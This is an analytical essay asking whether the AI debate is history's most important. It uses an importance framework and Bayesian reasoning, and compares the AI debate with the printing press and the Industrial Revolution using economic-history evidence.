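# Is the AI debate the most important in human history? How such claims are made and what would count as evidence

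## What it means to call a debate the most important in history

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise requires human thought. The debate over AI is about how capable these systems will become, who should control them, and whether governments should slow their development or ban some of it. Several participants have called this debate the most important in human history, while others say the same of the technology or of the present time. People made similar claims about earlier inventions and political struggles, and historians now know what came of many of them. To test the claim about AI in the same way, one first needs to know what each speaker is ranking, and then needs a definition of importance that allows one debate to be ranked above another.

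### Three different claims

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told the US Senate on 25 February 2026 that the world is at the beginning of "the most profound technological revolution in world history". According to the Congressional Record (2026), he then cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for the view that the AI revolution will be 10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and 10 times faster. Sanders concluded that it will have "100 times the impact". However, a change ten times as large that takes a tenth of the time is a hundred times as fast, but still only ten times as large. The pace may matter a good deal in itself, since people have less time to adjust.

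President Donald Trump, who calls the warnings about AI a hoax, ranks the technology about as high as Sanders does. He wrote in a September 2026 social media post, reprinted by Townhall (2026), that AI "will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet, itself". The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that he repeated the comparison with the Industrial Revolution before the UN General Assembly. Sanders wants a moratorium on new data centres and Trump wants as many as possible, so agreement about AI's importance evidently leads to very little agreement about policy.

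Other people rank the argument itself. *The Last Invention* is a podcast series from Longview, an investigative outlet, about how serious the threat from AI is. The newsletter Tangle introduced it as the story of "the debate of all debates", a description it credited to some of the smartest people in the United States. In Tangle's *Is this the last invention?*, the Longview reporters sort the participants into "Doomers", who want to stop the industry now, "Accelerationists", who want it to go faster, and "Scouts", who doubt that anyone can stop it and want society to prepare. Lanos goes further on the podcast page *The AI Argument*, writing that people are living inside "the most consequential argument humanity has ever had", but doesn't name any other arguments for comparison.

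A third group makes claims about the period itself. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment." International Business Times UK's *What Is the Singularity* describes the singularity as the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself faster than people can predict or control. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026, published in *Import AI 477* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also said that the singularity has begun, and stressed that it speeds up science as a whole. Neither man strictly uses a superlative, but Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* asks whether this is "the most decisive moment in the history of humankind" and answers that it would seem so. Optimists rank the period too. *The death of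 humanity* (Messer, 2026) dismisses the predictions of human extinction and expects "the most magical age in human history."

These are claims about a technology, a moment and a debate, and none of them implies either of the others.

A technology can be the most important in history without the debate about it being the most important debate. In the same speech in which he put AI above every earlier technology, Sanders said he was not aware of anyone in Congress who was even talking seriously about its effect on jobs. Two months earlier, in an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2025), he had complained that there had "not been one serious word of discussion" there. If he was right about both AI and Congress, the most important technology in history had arrived with hardly any debate in the legislature best placed to regulate it. Even a loud debate could be unimportant. If every large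 country would have built much the same systems within a few years of the others, and used them in much the same ways, whatever anyone argued, the debate would have changed nothing, even if AI mattered more than the steam engine.

Even if a technology is the most important in history, the present may not be the most important moment, because the choices that determine how the technology turns out may lie decades in the past, when engineers settled on a design, or decades ahead. A decisive moment also doesn't require one great technology. The philosopher Derek Parfit had two centuries of discoveries in mind when he wrote in 2011 that people now live during "the hinge of history". *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) opens with Parfit's remark and examines whether it is true. Philosophers still disagree about what makes a time influential, and *The hinge of history hypothesis*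 (Mogensen 2022) finds unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition. A decisive moment can also pass without a debate, if a few officials make the decision in secret.

Starting from the debate does not help. The argument over slavery did not concern an invention. The words "has ever had" cover only the past, whereas the hinge claim also compares the present with every future time. A debate could be the most consequential so far even if later centuries will matter far more than the one in which it takes place.

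### Significance, persistence and contingency

*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) provides the most explicit method for comparing very different kinds of historical events. It splits the value of a state of affairs into its significance, which is how much better or worse it makes the world per unit of time, and its persistence, which is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much of that value a particular event brought about. Estimating it requires knowing what would have happened without the event.

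The 2022 forum post *Visualizations of the significance–persistence–contingency framework* illustrates significance and persistence with the city of Oslo, which can spend a sum on flu vaccines or snow sculptures. Both matter for only one winter, but the vaccines have greater significance because they matter more during that time. Sculptures carved in stone instead may be less pretty, but they have greater persistence because they last longer. The post illustrates contingency with two improvements that will come anyway, one at the next step and the other at the step after. Introducing the later one today gains two steps, compared with one step for the earlier one.

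In the formal version, V is the total value that a state of affairs contributes, given the event, and T is the time for which it lasts. The symbol Δ stands for the difference the event makes to each. Then:

Significance = ΔV / ΔT

Persistence = T

Contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplying significance, persistence and contingency gives ΔV, the change in value that the event brought about, because the other terms cancel. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, a state of affairs could contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It holds in all four periods if the event happens, but only in the second and third otherwise. Persistence is therefore 4, and contingency is ½ because two of the four periods are due to the event. Significance is the average value over those two periods, (1 + 8) / 2 = 4.5. The product is 4.5 × 4 × ½ = 9, which matches the total value the event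 added, 1 + 8.

The factors are useful when nobody can add up the value directly but people can still make a rough guess at each factor. MacAskill and colleagues argue that even quite rough estimates can be informative when events differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

The formula is hard to apply to debates about technology because it works most naturally when an event makes a state of affairs last longer. If the event changes only how good or bad that state is, ΔT is zero and the significance is undefined. Much of the argument over AI is of this kind, since it concerns the terms on which people will use systems that will exist in any case. MacAskill and colleagues sketch an alternative that avoids dividing by ΔT, in which significance is V / T and contingency is the proportional change in V. Another solution is to describe the state of affairs more narrowly. A debate may have no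 effect on whether AI exists but a large effect on whether it exists under binding safety rules, so a claim about the debate has to use the narrower description.

### Leverage, and a debate that beats a bigger subject

People argue about outcomes that are still uncertain, and an argument rarely does more than make one outcome more likely. MacAskill and colleagues allow for uncertainty by replacing value and duration with their expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. In their alternative version, they treat the probability of the state of affairs as a separate factor. They do not apply any of this to debates, so the extension that follows is not theirs, though it stays close to what they wrote.

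Call the change that a debate makes to the probability of an outcome its leverage. The importance of the debate is then roughly

significance × persistence × leverage

where persistence now means how long the outcome lasts if it comes about. (MacAskill and colleagues use the word "leverage" for something else, namely how much easier progress on a problem is at the current margin than on average.) Contingency has not dropped out. Leverage compares the world with the debate to the world without it, so it measures contingency with respect to the debate itself.

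Suppose a debate raises the probability of an outcome from 25% to 75%, so its leverage is 50 percentage points. If the subject has significance 10 and the outcome lasts 100 years, the score is 10 × 100 × 0.5 = 500. The original formula gives the same score. The expected duration rises from 25 years to 75, so persistence is 75, contingency is 50/75, and the score is 10 × 75 × ⅔ = 500. The two formulas agree as long as the debate affects only whether the outcome happens, not how good it is or how long it lasts.

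Now take a subject a hundred times as significant, with a debate that shifts the probability by a tenth of a percentage point.

| Debate | Significance per year | Years | Leverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller subject | 10 | 100 | 50 points | 500 |
| Larger subject | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 point | 100 |
| Larger subject, more leverage | 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 point | 500 |
| Larger subject, longer horizon | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 point | 10,000 |

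In the first two rows, the debate about the smaller subject was five times as important as the debate about the larger one. Anyone who wants to rank the AI debate first therefore has to address leverage, because more evidence about how much AI matters is not enough.

The comparison in the third row is less secure, because half a percentage point of leverage is enough to bring the larger subject's total up to the other's. It is hard to see how anyone could tell 0.1 of a point from 0.5 for an event that happens once. Rough estimates are good enough when the totals differ by many orders of magnitude, but here the uncertainty in a single factor is as large as the gap between the debates. The Oslo post adds that an expected value can depend almost entirely on outlying scenarios, say with a probability of 1 to 5% and at least a hundred times the impact of the likely ones, and that good data about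 such scenarios are much harder to get. The arguments about AI that end in human extinction depend on scenarios of this kind.

A debate usually bears on several outcomes at once, such as AI's effects on employment and warfare, so its full score is the sum of its scores for each. Leverage can also be negative, because a campaign may provoke a reaction that makes its own goal less likely, or may succeed and do harm. The size of the score, whether positive or negative, measures how much the debate mattered.

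### What else a ranking has to fix

The fourth row of the table shows how much the ranking depends on the horizon. Over a century, the smaller subject ranks higher. If the outcome of the larger one lasts 10,000 years and those years count, the larger one scores twenty times as high as the smaller, with the same leverage as before. In his Senate speech, Sanders cited a report he had released, which found that automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. Ten years is a reasonable horizon for a labour committee, but someone worried about the permanent loss of human control is considering a period with no obvious end. Both can call the AI debate the most important in history while disagreeing about almost every number behind that claim.

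That report also concerns workers in one country, which raises the question of who the debate is important to. When Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in the post quoted above, he was ranking AI by its importance to a nation competing with others, and the winner's gain may be somebody else's loss. A claim about human history presumably counts everyone, and whether that includes people not yet born makes an enormous difference.

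Such claims also use different measures of importance. In another post of September 2026, Trump called AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", ahead of oil, gold and diamonds, as quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. That could be true even if AI left politics and war much as they were. Sanders told CBS News the next day that AI's potential danger is "probably greater than nuclear weapons", according to Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*. He was comparing AI with only one other technology, and only by how dangerous it is.

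Whether a superlative is true often depends more on the comparison class, or set of rivals, than on anything about AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governing AI is "the most important global security issue facing the world today", in the wording of Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. His claim ranks AI governance only against the other security issues of 2026, while Lanos's ranks the AI debate against every argument people have ever had. Speakers also slide from a narrow class to a wide one. Sanders called the spending on AI the most significant investment in human history, and his figure was $670 billion in one year from four companies, ten times what the country spent annually on the Moon landing as a share of GDP. The comparison is striking, but it covers only one programme and leaves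 out railways and the rebuilding of cities after wars.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a single debate. Arguments about chatbots and children, about data centres and about human extinction are all called the AI debate. If they count as one debate, then so should all the arguments ever held about religion, or all those about who should govern, and either would be a strong rival. If only the argument over extinction counts, then it should be compared with individual campaigns and treaties. Grouping the AI arguments together while splitting up the others settles the comparison in AI's favour before it begins.

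Who makes the judgment also matters. Participants know the details but not the outcome, and some of them sell the product they are describing. Historians know the outcome and don't have that financial interest, but their verdict comes too late to help anyone decide what to do. They also have to infer what would have happened without the debate.

### Base rates, priors and likelihood ratios

Nobody can yet observe the outcome of the AI debate, so a judgement about where it ranks in importance has to be a probability. For example, if it rains in a town on one day in ten, the base rate of rain there is 10%. Someone who knows only this should start by giving rain a probability of 10%, and this starting figure is called the prior. The prior can differ from the overall base rate. In November, it makes sense to start from the frequency of rain in November.

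Then the person looks out of the window and sees dark clouds. Suppose such clouds appear on 80% of mornings before rain and 20% of mornings before a dry day. They are four times as likely if rain is coming as if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is four. Multiplying the original odds of rain, 1 to 9, by four gives 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The clouds are therefore good evidence of rain, even though the day will probably stay dry.

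A neighbour who announces rain every morning provides no evidence about the weather, even if the neighbour is sincere. The announcement is equally probable on wet and dry days, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of rain do not change. If people tend to call the major debate of their own time the most important ever, then such claims about AI are similarly weak evidence. We can check how strong that tendency is by looking at earlier debates, which supply the base rate.

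Public alarm is a somewhat better sign, though not a very strong one. In a September 2026 POLITICO poll cited by Townhall, 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. This is some evidence, because a debate that nobody follows is unlikely to influence governments. But people can be just as frightened when a debate changes nothing. Stronger evidence would be something that rarely happens unless the debate has an effect, such as a law or a halt in development with no other plausible cause.

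A claim that something is the most important of its kind has a low prior probability, because only one candidate can come first. If a thousand past debates were serious candidates and nothing distinguished them, each would start with odds of 1 to 999. Five independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the clouds, would multiply those odds by 1,024 and bring the probability to about one half. The figure of a thousand is arbitrary, and the candidates do not start equal, since a dispute that affects every country is more likely to come first than one over a single border. Independence is harder to achieve, because five company heads who read the same forecasts and talk to one another do not provide five independent pieces of evidence.

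## The printing press: how large effects are traced to one invention

Printing is one of AI's strongest rivals in any ranking of technologies, and writers on AI often cite it as a precedent. *Can Transformative AI Shape a New Age for Our Civilization?* (López Lobo and Del Ser Lorente, 2024) credits the press with fuelling the Renaissance, the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution. The press can only have helped along the Renaissance, which was already well under way in Italy when Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. The Reformation, the Protestant break with the Catholic Church, began later, in 1517, so printing could have helped cause it. But the fall of Constantinople and Columbus's voyages also came between 1450 and 1517, and each could have contributed to what followed. Economic historians have tried to isolate printing's effect.

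### Cheaper books, and many more of them

Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, reports that the real price of books fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. In the Dutch figures he cites, the price then took three centuries to halve. Dittmar and Skipper Seabold later estimated that prices fell by 2.4% a year for over a century, or 1.7% after allowing for differences in content and format (quoted in Conversable Economist, *What Did Gutenberg's Printing Press Actually Change?*, 2019). Even at the slower rate, a book would cost about 82% less after a hundred years. Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, reports that prices fell by around 85%, but he attributes part of the fall to better papermaking and oil-based ink.

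The figures for output are rougher. Rubin cites nearly eight million printed books by 1500, while Fourie, in *What is an Incunabulum?*, gives about 20 million volumes for the first fifty years and almost 200 million for the next century. Scribes were copying an estimated 50,000 manuscripts a year by Gutenberg's time, according to *From Incunables to iPhones*, a 2023 Quillette magazine article. If these figures are about right, printers averaged three to eight times the scribes' annual output in the first fifty years and about forty times over the next century.

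Scribes had also been producing more books. Growing towns and new universities had raised demand for manuscripts since about 1300, and according to Quillette, manuscript output kept rising for a couple of decades after the Gutenberg Bible. Without the press, hand-copied books would therefore have kept multiplying, although it is hard to imagine scribes producing two million volumes a year.

### What people said at the time

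In 1474 Werner Rolewinck, a monk in Cologne, wrote that printing had opened a treasure house of knowledge, with countless works "now translated into all languages". VoxEU's *Information Technology and Economic Change* opens with the passage. Rolewinck was right that printing mattered, but he overstated the range of languages, since 72% of the books printed before 1500 were in Latin.

In his *In Praise of Scribes* of 1492, Johannes Trithemius, the abbot of Sponheim, urged monks to go on copying by hand, because parchment would last a thousand years and a printed paper book perhaps two hundred. Many paper books of his time have lasted more than five hundred years. He also argued that copying was good for the monks who did it. He nonetheless sent his treatise to a printer in Mainz, and the scribes' trade soon collapsed.

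Protestants praised printing the most and also gained the most from it. Martin Luther called it "God's highest and ultimate gift of grace", and *The Typographical Reformation*, in First Things, describes the same belief among other sixteenth-century Protestants, including the English writer John Foxe.

In 1620 the English philosopher Francis Bacon came much closer to a modern ranking. He wrote in *Novum Organum* that printing, gunpowder and the compass had changed the whole face of the world, and that no empire, religious sect or star seemed to have had more influence on human affairs. Unlike most people who make such claims, he said what he was comparing the inventions with, and he had 170 years of hindsight on printing. The historian Fernand Braudel drew up almost the same list in 1979, naming printing, artillery and ocean navigation. His list only weakly confirms Bacon's, because historians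 had been repeating Bacon's for centuries.

### Did cities with a press grow faster?

Dittmar looked for the press's economic effect in the growth of city populations. Deaths exceeded births in European towns, so a town could grow only by attracting migrants, which it did mostly by being prosperous. He compared the growth of 205 cities where printers had set up a press by 1500 with that of cities without one, allowing for size, ports, rivers, universities, capital status and the security of property.

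Cities with early presses and cities without them grew at about the same rate between 1400 and 1500. Over the next century, the cities with early presses grew about 20 percentage points more than the others. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for 18% of all city growth in that century, assuming that cities with presses didn't take their migrants from cities without them.

Printers may have picked towns that were about to flourish, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that changes a city's chance of having a press but affects its growth in no other way. Casting metal type required an alloy of lead, tin and antimony. Printers kept the proportions secret, and the first known published instructions date from 1540. Nearly all the men who carried the technique abroad were Germans, and most had learned it from Gutenberg and his partners or from former apprentices.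 A city near Mainz was therefore more likely to get a press early, whatever its prospects.

In Dittmar's estimates, being about 2.7 times as far away lowered a city's probability of having an early press by 0.06 and its growth by 0.03 on a logarithmic scale. If distance affected growth only through the press, the effect of a press is 0.03 divided by 0.06, or about 0.5. With unrounded numbers and some statistical adjustment, Dittmar gets 0.58, which means that a press raised a city's growth over the century by 78 percentage points.

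That estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is 0.29, so the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the population. The benefit was also concentrated in ports. Among the cities with continuous population records, only 16 ports had an early press, and they grew enormously, while the 67 inland cities with a press had a small advantage that could be due to chance. Dittmar's explanation is that printers produced hundreds of manuals on arithmetic, bookkeeping and exchange rates, which were most useful to merchants who could ship goods cheaply by water. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold also found that cities whose printers published more business education grew faster, so the content of the books seems to have mattered as well as the presence of a press.

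Economists who study whole countries have found no effect. Gregory Clark, an economic historian, called the press's macroeconomic impact "unmeasurably small" because books were a tiny part of the economy. Both findings could be true if printing made certain cities richer without measurably raising national income. Anyone who ranks the press by its effect on production will place it much lower than Bacon did.

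### Did the press cause the Reformation?

Historians have argued for centuries about whether the printing press caused the Reformation. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who admired the press, refused in 1958 to revive "the ridiculous thesis that the Reformation was the child of the printing press". Rubin tested the thesis with data on which cities in western and central Europe had become Protestant by 1530, 1560 and 1600. In a simple comparison, cities with a press were less likely to turn Protestant, but they were also larger and more often had a bishop, and both made conversion less likely. Rubin first controlled for such differences and then used distance from Mainz, as Dittmar had.

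| Protestant by | Effect of an early press, with controls | Effect using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

The figures in the last column are very large, given that only about a third of German-speaking cities had adopted the Reformation by 1530. Rubin attributes the gap between the columns to the Church being one of the best early customers for printing, which drew presses to places where it was strong. A comparison that ignores this understates how much the press helped Protestants. He suggests that the effect faded because printing spread everywhere, while politics and the Catholic revival decided which cities stayed Protestant.

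The published version, Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2014), reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600. The estimate is less secure for 1600 than for the other two dates. In a footnote to the earlier version, Rubin notes that a different statistical method gave a slightly negative estimate for 1600, though it was too imprecise to mean much.

Both studies use distance from Mainz as their instrument, and Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, an unpublished draft, argues that it is unreliable. Her detailed evidence concerns Wittenberg, Luther's town, which other economists use in the same way to study Protestantism. Among 63 cities that printed Luther's work by 1530, those closer to Wittenberg did not start any earlier. Her simulations also show that distance from an arbitrary point often appears to predict the spread of an idea that had a different centre, or none, because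 neighbouring places resemble each other. She thinks this applies to Mainz too. Dittmar had tried a similar check, replacing Mainz with Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and only Mainz gave a significant result. That supports the instrument, although five cities are not many. The trade secret also gives a better reason to expect distance to matter for type than for sermons. A more worrying result is that Rubin, using a different set of cities, found no relationship between distance from Mainz and growth in the sixteenth century. Dittmar's larger estimate depends on that relationship.

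Even if both results hold, the press was one cause among several. Cantoni (2011), in *Adopting a New Religion*, argues that Protestantism spread outwards from Wittenberg because territorial lords took a risk in converting and were safer if a powerful neighbour had gone first. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that print played a crucial part in Germany, where Luther's side dominated the presses, but doubt that the German pattern holds elsewhere. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, found that towns with a public mechanical clock were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500, apparently because people who could build clocks could also build presses. Some of the effects attributed to the press might therefore be due to these earlier mechanical skills.

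The effects also can't simply be added up. If the press spread Protestantism, and Protestants then prospered because they taught their children to read, one study may count that prosperity as an effect of printing and another as an effect of religion. Some of the effects were also terrible. Dittmar suggests that religious wars, which printed propaganda helped to provoke, may have cancelled the press's benefits in German and Dutch cities. Any overall assessment of the press has to attribute some share of the Thirty Years' War to it, and nobody knows how large that share is.

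### The machine and the people who ran it

Elizabeth Eisenstein made the best-known case for the press itself in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). She argued that printing, unlike copying by hand, spread texts widely, made copies nearly identical, and preserved texts, because one that exists in a thousand copies is hard to lose. An astronomer could for the first time compare rival tables side by side and send corrections to readers whose copies had the same pages. Printers could also correct old errors in each new edition, instead of adding new ones with every copy as scribes had.

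Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early readers had no good reason to trust a printed page. Piracy was common, and printers changed texts without asking. When Galileo published his observations of the Moon in 1610, a pirated edition appeared in Frankfurt the same year, with crude woodcuts in place of his engravings. In Johns's account, people later made print reliable. The Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers, kept a register of who owned which text, and authors learned which printers they could rely on.

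The evidence from cities doesn't settle this dispute because population counts don't measure how much people trusted books. Dittmar and Seabold's finding that content mattered fits Johns's view fairly well. But Eisenstein's argument requires only that people could not have achieved the same things without the press, and she seems to be right about preservation and the number of copies. If Johns is right about trust, though, some of the effects people attribute to the press came from the rules that grew up around it, and people could argue about those rules.

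### Movable type before Gutenberg

China and Korea had movable type before Europe did. Bi Sheng made it from baked clay in China in the 1040s, and Korean printers were using metal type by 1377, the date of the oldest surviving book printed with it. These earlier cases allow two separate tests of contingency.

The first concerns the inventor. People in China, Korea and Germany all arrived at movable type, and others were trying to develop printing in Avignon and Haarlem during Gutenberg's lifetime, so Europe would very likely have had it soon without him. If he brought it forward by 20 years and printing has mattered for 500, his contingency by the formula given earlier is 20/500, or 4%. The 20 years is an invented figure, but even a century would give only 20%.

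The other test is whether the technology produces the same results wherever it appears. Movable type did not, since China and Korea both used it and neither had a Reformation. Chinese printers had long carved whole pages into wooden blocks, which suited a script with thousands of characters and could be stored for reprinting, so movable type remained a minority method there. In Korea the court controlled much of the casting and printed in small runs, largely for officials. Europe had an alphabet of a few dozen signs, merchants who wanted manuals, and hundreds of towns under rival rulers. The press's effects in Europe depended on those conditions, so a ranking that gives the press all the credit omits part of the cause.

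### What the arguments about print altered

People hardly debated printing in its first fifty years, so there is little debate from that period to rank by importance. Printing fell outside the existing guild rules, and neither governments nor the Church regulated it. The Church was itself ordering printed indulgences and prayer books, and Rubin doubts that it could have suppressed printing even if it had wanted to. Prices fell most steeply in those years and printing spread to some 200 cities, so debate had almost no influence on whether Europe would have the press.

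Rulers and clergy began to argue in earnest about the printing press once they saw how Luther had used it. In 1559 Rome issued its Index of Prohibited Books, which barred Catholics from reading the works it listed and remained in force until 1966. Its effect was local. The astronomer Owen Gingerich, who tracked down about 600 early copies of Copernicus's *On the Revolutions*, found that owners in Italy had censored most of their copies as Rome instructed, while owners elsewhere had censored hardly any. Galileo, by then under house arrest near Florence, published his last great work in Protestant Leiden. As long as some rulers allowed books that others banned, censorship more often changed where a book was printed than prevented its printing.

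The more famous debate was in England, where Parliament ordered in 1643 that a licenser approve every book before publication. The next year the poet John Milton attacked the order in *Areopagitica*, which many readers still regard as the classic defence of a free press. Parliament ignored him, and Milton worked as a licenser for a time in the 1650s. When licensing lapsed in 1695, the House of Commons gave mostly practical reasons, complaining about the Stationers' monopoly and a badly drafted law. *Areopagitica* therefore had little visible influence in its first fifty years. It may have had a good deal over three hundred years, since later campaigners in France and the United States quoted it, but they had other arguments and might have won without Milton's.

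Economists could estimate the effects of the press by comparing cities near Mainz with cities far from it. Nobody has found a comparable way to measure the effects of a pamphlet, so the importance of the debate over print is even less certain than that of the press. On the available evidence, the press belongs near the top of a list of technologies, but the debate over it belongs well down a list of debates. The best argument for ranking the debate higher is that it helped to establish press freedom, a rule about how people may use the press.

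## Industrialisation: the largest measured change, noticed late

The Industrial Revolution, the shift from farming and handwork to mechanised production that began in Britain around 1760, is the event people most often compare with AI. Economists find no effect of the printing press in national income figures, but the effects of industrialisation are clear in almost every long data series that historians have assembled. Most people who lived through its first decades did not know it was happening. When they did begin to argue about it, they argued mainly about whether machines were taking workers' jobs.

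### Six measures over three thousand years

Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 study *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* tried to measure the change. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, but published the study as a personal project. He listed the aspects of human well-being that seemed most fundamental to him and looked for a measure of each that went back to 1000 BCE. He then compared the changes before 1760 with those after 1800.

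Muehlhauser found usable figures for six measures. Life expectancy came from demographers' estimates and income per head from the economist Brad DeLong. The poverty data start in 1820. Energy use and military power came from the historian Ian Morris, who had estimated both for the most developed region of the West and of the East at each date. For democracy, Muehlhauser used Polity IV, a dataset that scores governments from 1800 onwards.

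| Measure | Before about 1800 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth, world | 25 to 30 years | about 66 years by 2000 |
| GDP per head, world (1990 dollars) | 90 to 200 | 300 in 1850, 679 in 1900, 6,539 in 2000 |
| Extreme poverty, world | nearly everyone | steady fall from 1820 |
| Energy used per person per day | very slow rise | steep rise from just after 1800 |
| War-making capacity (Morris's scale) | under 0.2 points before 1600 | 250 points for the West in 2000 |
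| People living in a democracy | 0.69% in 1800 | steep rise |

Average life expectancy may have changed by about five years over the whole earlier period, and then rose by about 36. Income per head grew more than thirtyfold in two centuries. Muehlhauser also marked other major events on his charts and found no lasting change of remotely similar size. He estimates that the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's population in eight years and the Second World War 2.9% in six, but neither changed the long-run trends. The curves are also flat in the centuries between Gutenberg and industrialisation.

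Some of that flatness comes from how Muehlhauser drew the charts. Early data on life expectancy and poverty are so sparse that he used gently rising lines. The democracy curve is at zero before 1800 because Polity IV has no earlier scores. These gaps probably don't matter much, since the errors would have to be enormous to hide a second change of this size. A more serious problem is that income, energy use and military power all grow with production, so the six curves provide fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. Military power is also an odd measure of well-being, because it measures how much the world changed, not whether the change was good. Muehlhauser uses it as a stand-in for technology in general, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world can fly passengers too.

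His method also gives no weight to losses from which the averages recover. A war that kills tens of millions of people appears as only a small kink in a population chart. Anyone who thinks those deaths matter in themselves will rank the wars and plagues much higher than he does.

Muehlhauser assumes that the Industrial Revolution produced all six changes, but says this is "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove". He also considers whether an earlier event could have had a large effect that doesn't appear on the charts. Some historians think the Black Death loosened medieval society and so led to the Renaissance, modern science and eventually industry. Muehlhauser finds this argument possible but very speculative. One could make a similar argument for printing. Historians agree that industrialisation needed several conditions at once. Heron of Alexandria described a working steam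 engine in antiquity, but no industrial revolution followed.

### What he could not measure

Subjective well-being, meaning how people feel and how satisfied they are with their lives, is at the top of Muehlhauser's list of what matters. Researchers began to survey it only recently, so there is no long-run data. People who live today in conditions like those before 1800 report low satisfaction, which suggests that industrialisation made people happier. But people get used to their circumstances, and most medieval peasants had never seen anything better. Muehlhauser couldn't tell which consideration was stronger. He had no long-run data on trust and community either.

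He thought the share of people who were not slaves would be the best measure of political freedom, better than democracy. He started to collect estimates region by region but gave up before he had a worldwide figure. Slavery had largely died out in northern Europe by the late Middle Ages while it flourished in the Islamic world, and it is hard to say whether serfs should count as slaves. A curve of this share might not have bent upwards with the others. British cotton mills bought much of their raw material from plantations in the American South, and the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 900,000 in 1800 to almost four million in 1860.

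The choice of period matters as much as the choice of measures. Gallardo Albarrán (2022), in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*, describes an index of welfare in England that he built with Herman de Jong from wages, life expectancy, working hours and inequality. Between 1760 and 1800 life expectancy rose by five years, but real wages fell, hours lengthened and inequality grew. On balance, welfare fell by about 0.3% a year, then rose by about 0.7% a year until 1850. At those rates, the average person was only about a quarter better off in 1850 than in 1760. GDP per head overstates the gain because it doesn't fall when people work longer for the same pay, and annual working time rose from roughly 2,500 hours to 3,200 over the period.

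National averages also hide large differences between places. Maw reports in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* that life expectancy around 1840 was 45 years in rural Surrey and 25 in Manchester, the leading factory town. Manchester's figure is at the bottom of the range Muehlhauser gives for the pre-industrial world. Yet wages grew fastest in the industrial north and stagnated in the rural south, so a labourer who moved to Manchester could expect higher pay but a shorter life. British men also became shorter on average, a sign of poor diet or disease in childhood.

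Most of the improvement in health came much later. Life expectancy in England and Wales was about 40 in 1850 and reached 60 only in the 1920s. Maw attributes this rise mainly to public health measures, medicine, better diets and education. Industry helped to pay for these, but sanitary reformers and doctors deserve some of the credit that Muehlhauser's charts give to industrialisation. If the ranking had covered only English workers up to 1850, the Industrial Revolution would have looked mixed and rather modest. It ranks first because its effects spread to other countries and kept growing.

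### Why electricity ranks lower

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) offer a way to rank technologies without adding up their value. They call a change transformative if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They then consider how many parts of life the change affects (its breadth) and how large the effects are (its extremity).

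This gives them three levels. A narrowly transformative technology irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. A transformative one changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A radically transformative one causes change so extreme that it shows up in the basic measures of human progress. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have reached this highest level.

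Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology, along with steam power, railways and computers. These technologies start with a lot of room for improvement, and people eventually use them for many purposes across most of the economy and build further inventions on them. The economic gains often come late, because the technology is of limited use until people have reorganised their work. Factory owners gained little when they merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, and much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

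Nuclear weapons differ because they have hardly any use outside war and diplomacy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone nonetheless call them transformative, since governments can't forget how to make them and must take them into account in any conflict between great powers. The weapons' placement on the lowest level reflects their effects so far. It would be a poor estimate of their potential effects, since a large nuclear war might reverse most of the gains in Muehlhauser's charts.

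They rank industrialisation above electricity because they think no single technology has changed the measures of human progress as much. They rely on Muehlhauser's study and on the same figures from DeLong and Morris, so their ranking does not independently confirm his. They also define the Industrial Revolution as the whole transition to lasting growth, rather than just the arrival of steam and factories. By DeLong's estimates, world income per head rose roughly three and a half times in the nineteenth century and almost ten times in the twentieth, when electricity and the combustion engine were spreading. A good part of the rise that puts industrialisation first must therefore be due to technologies they rank below it, and an era defined this broadly will nearly always rank above any one invention made during it.

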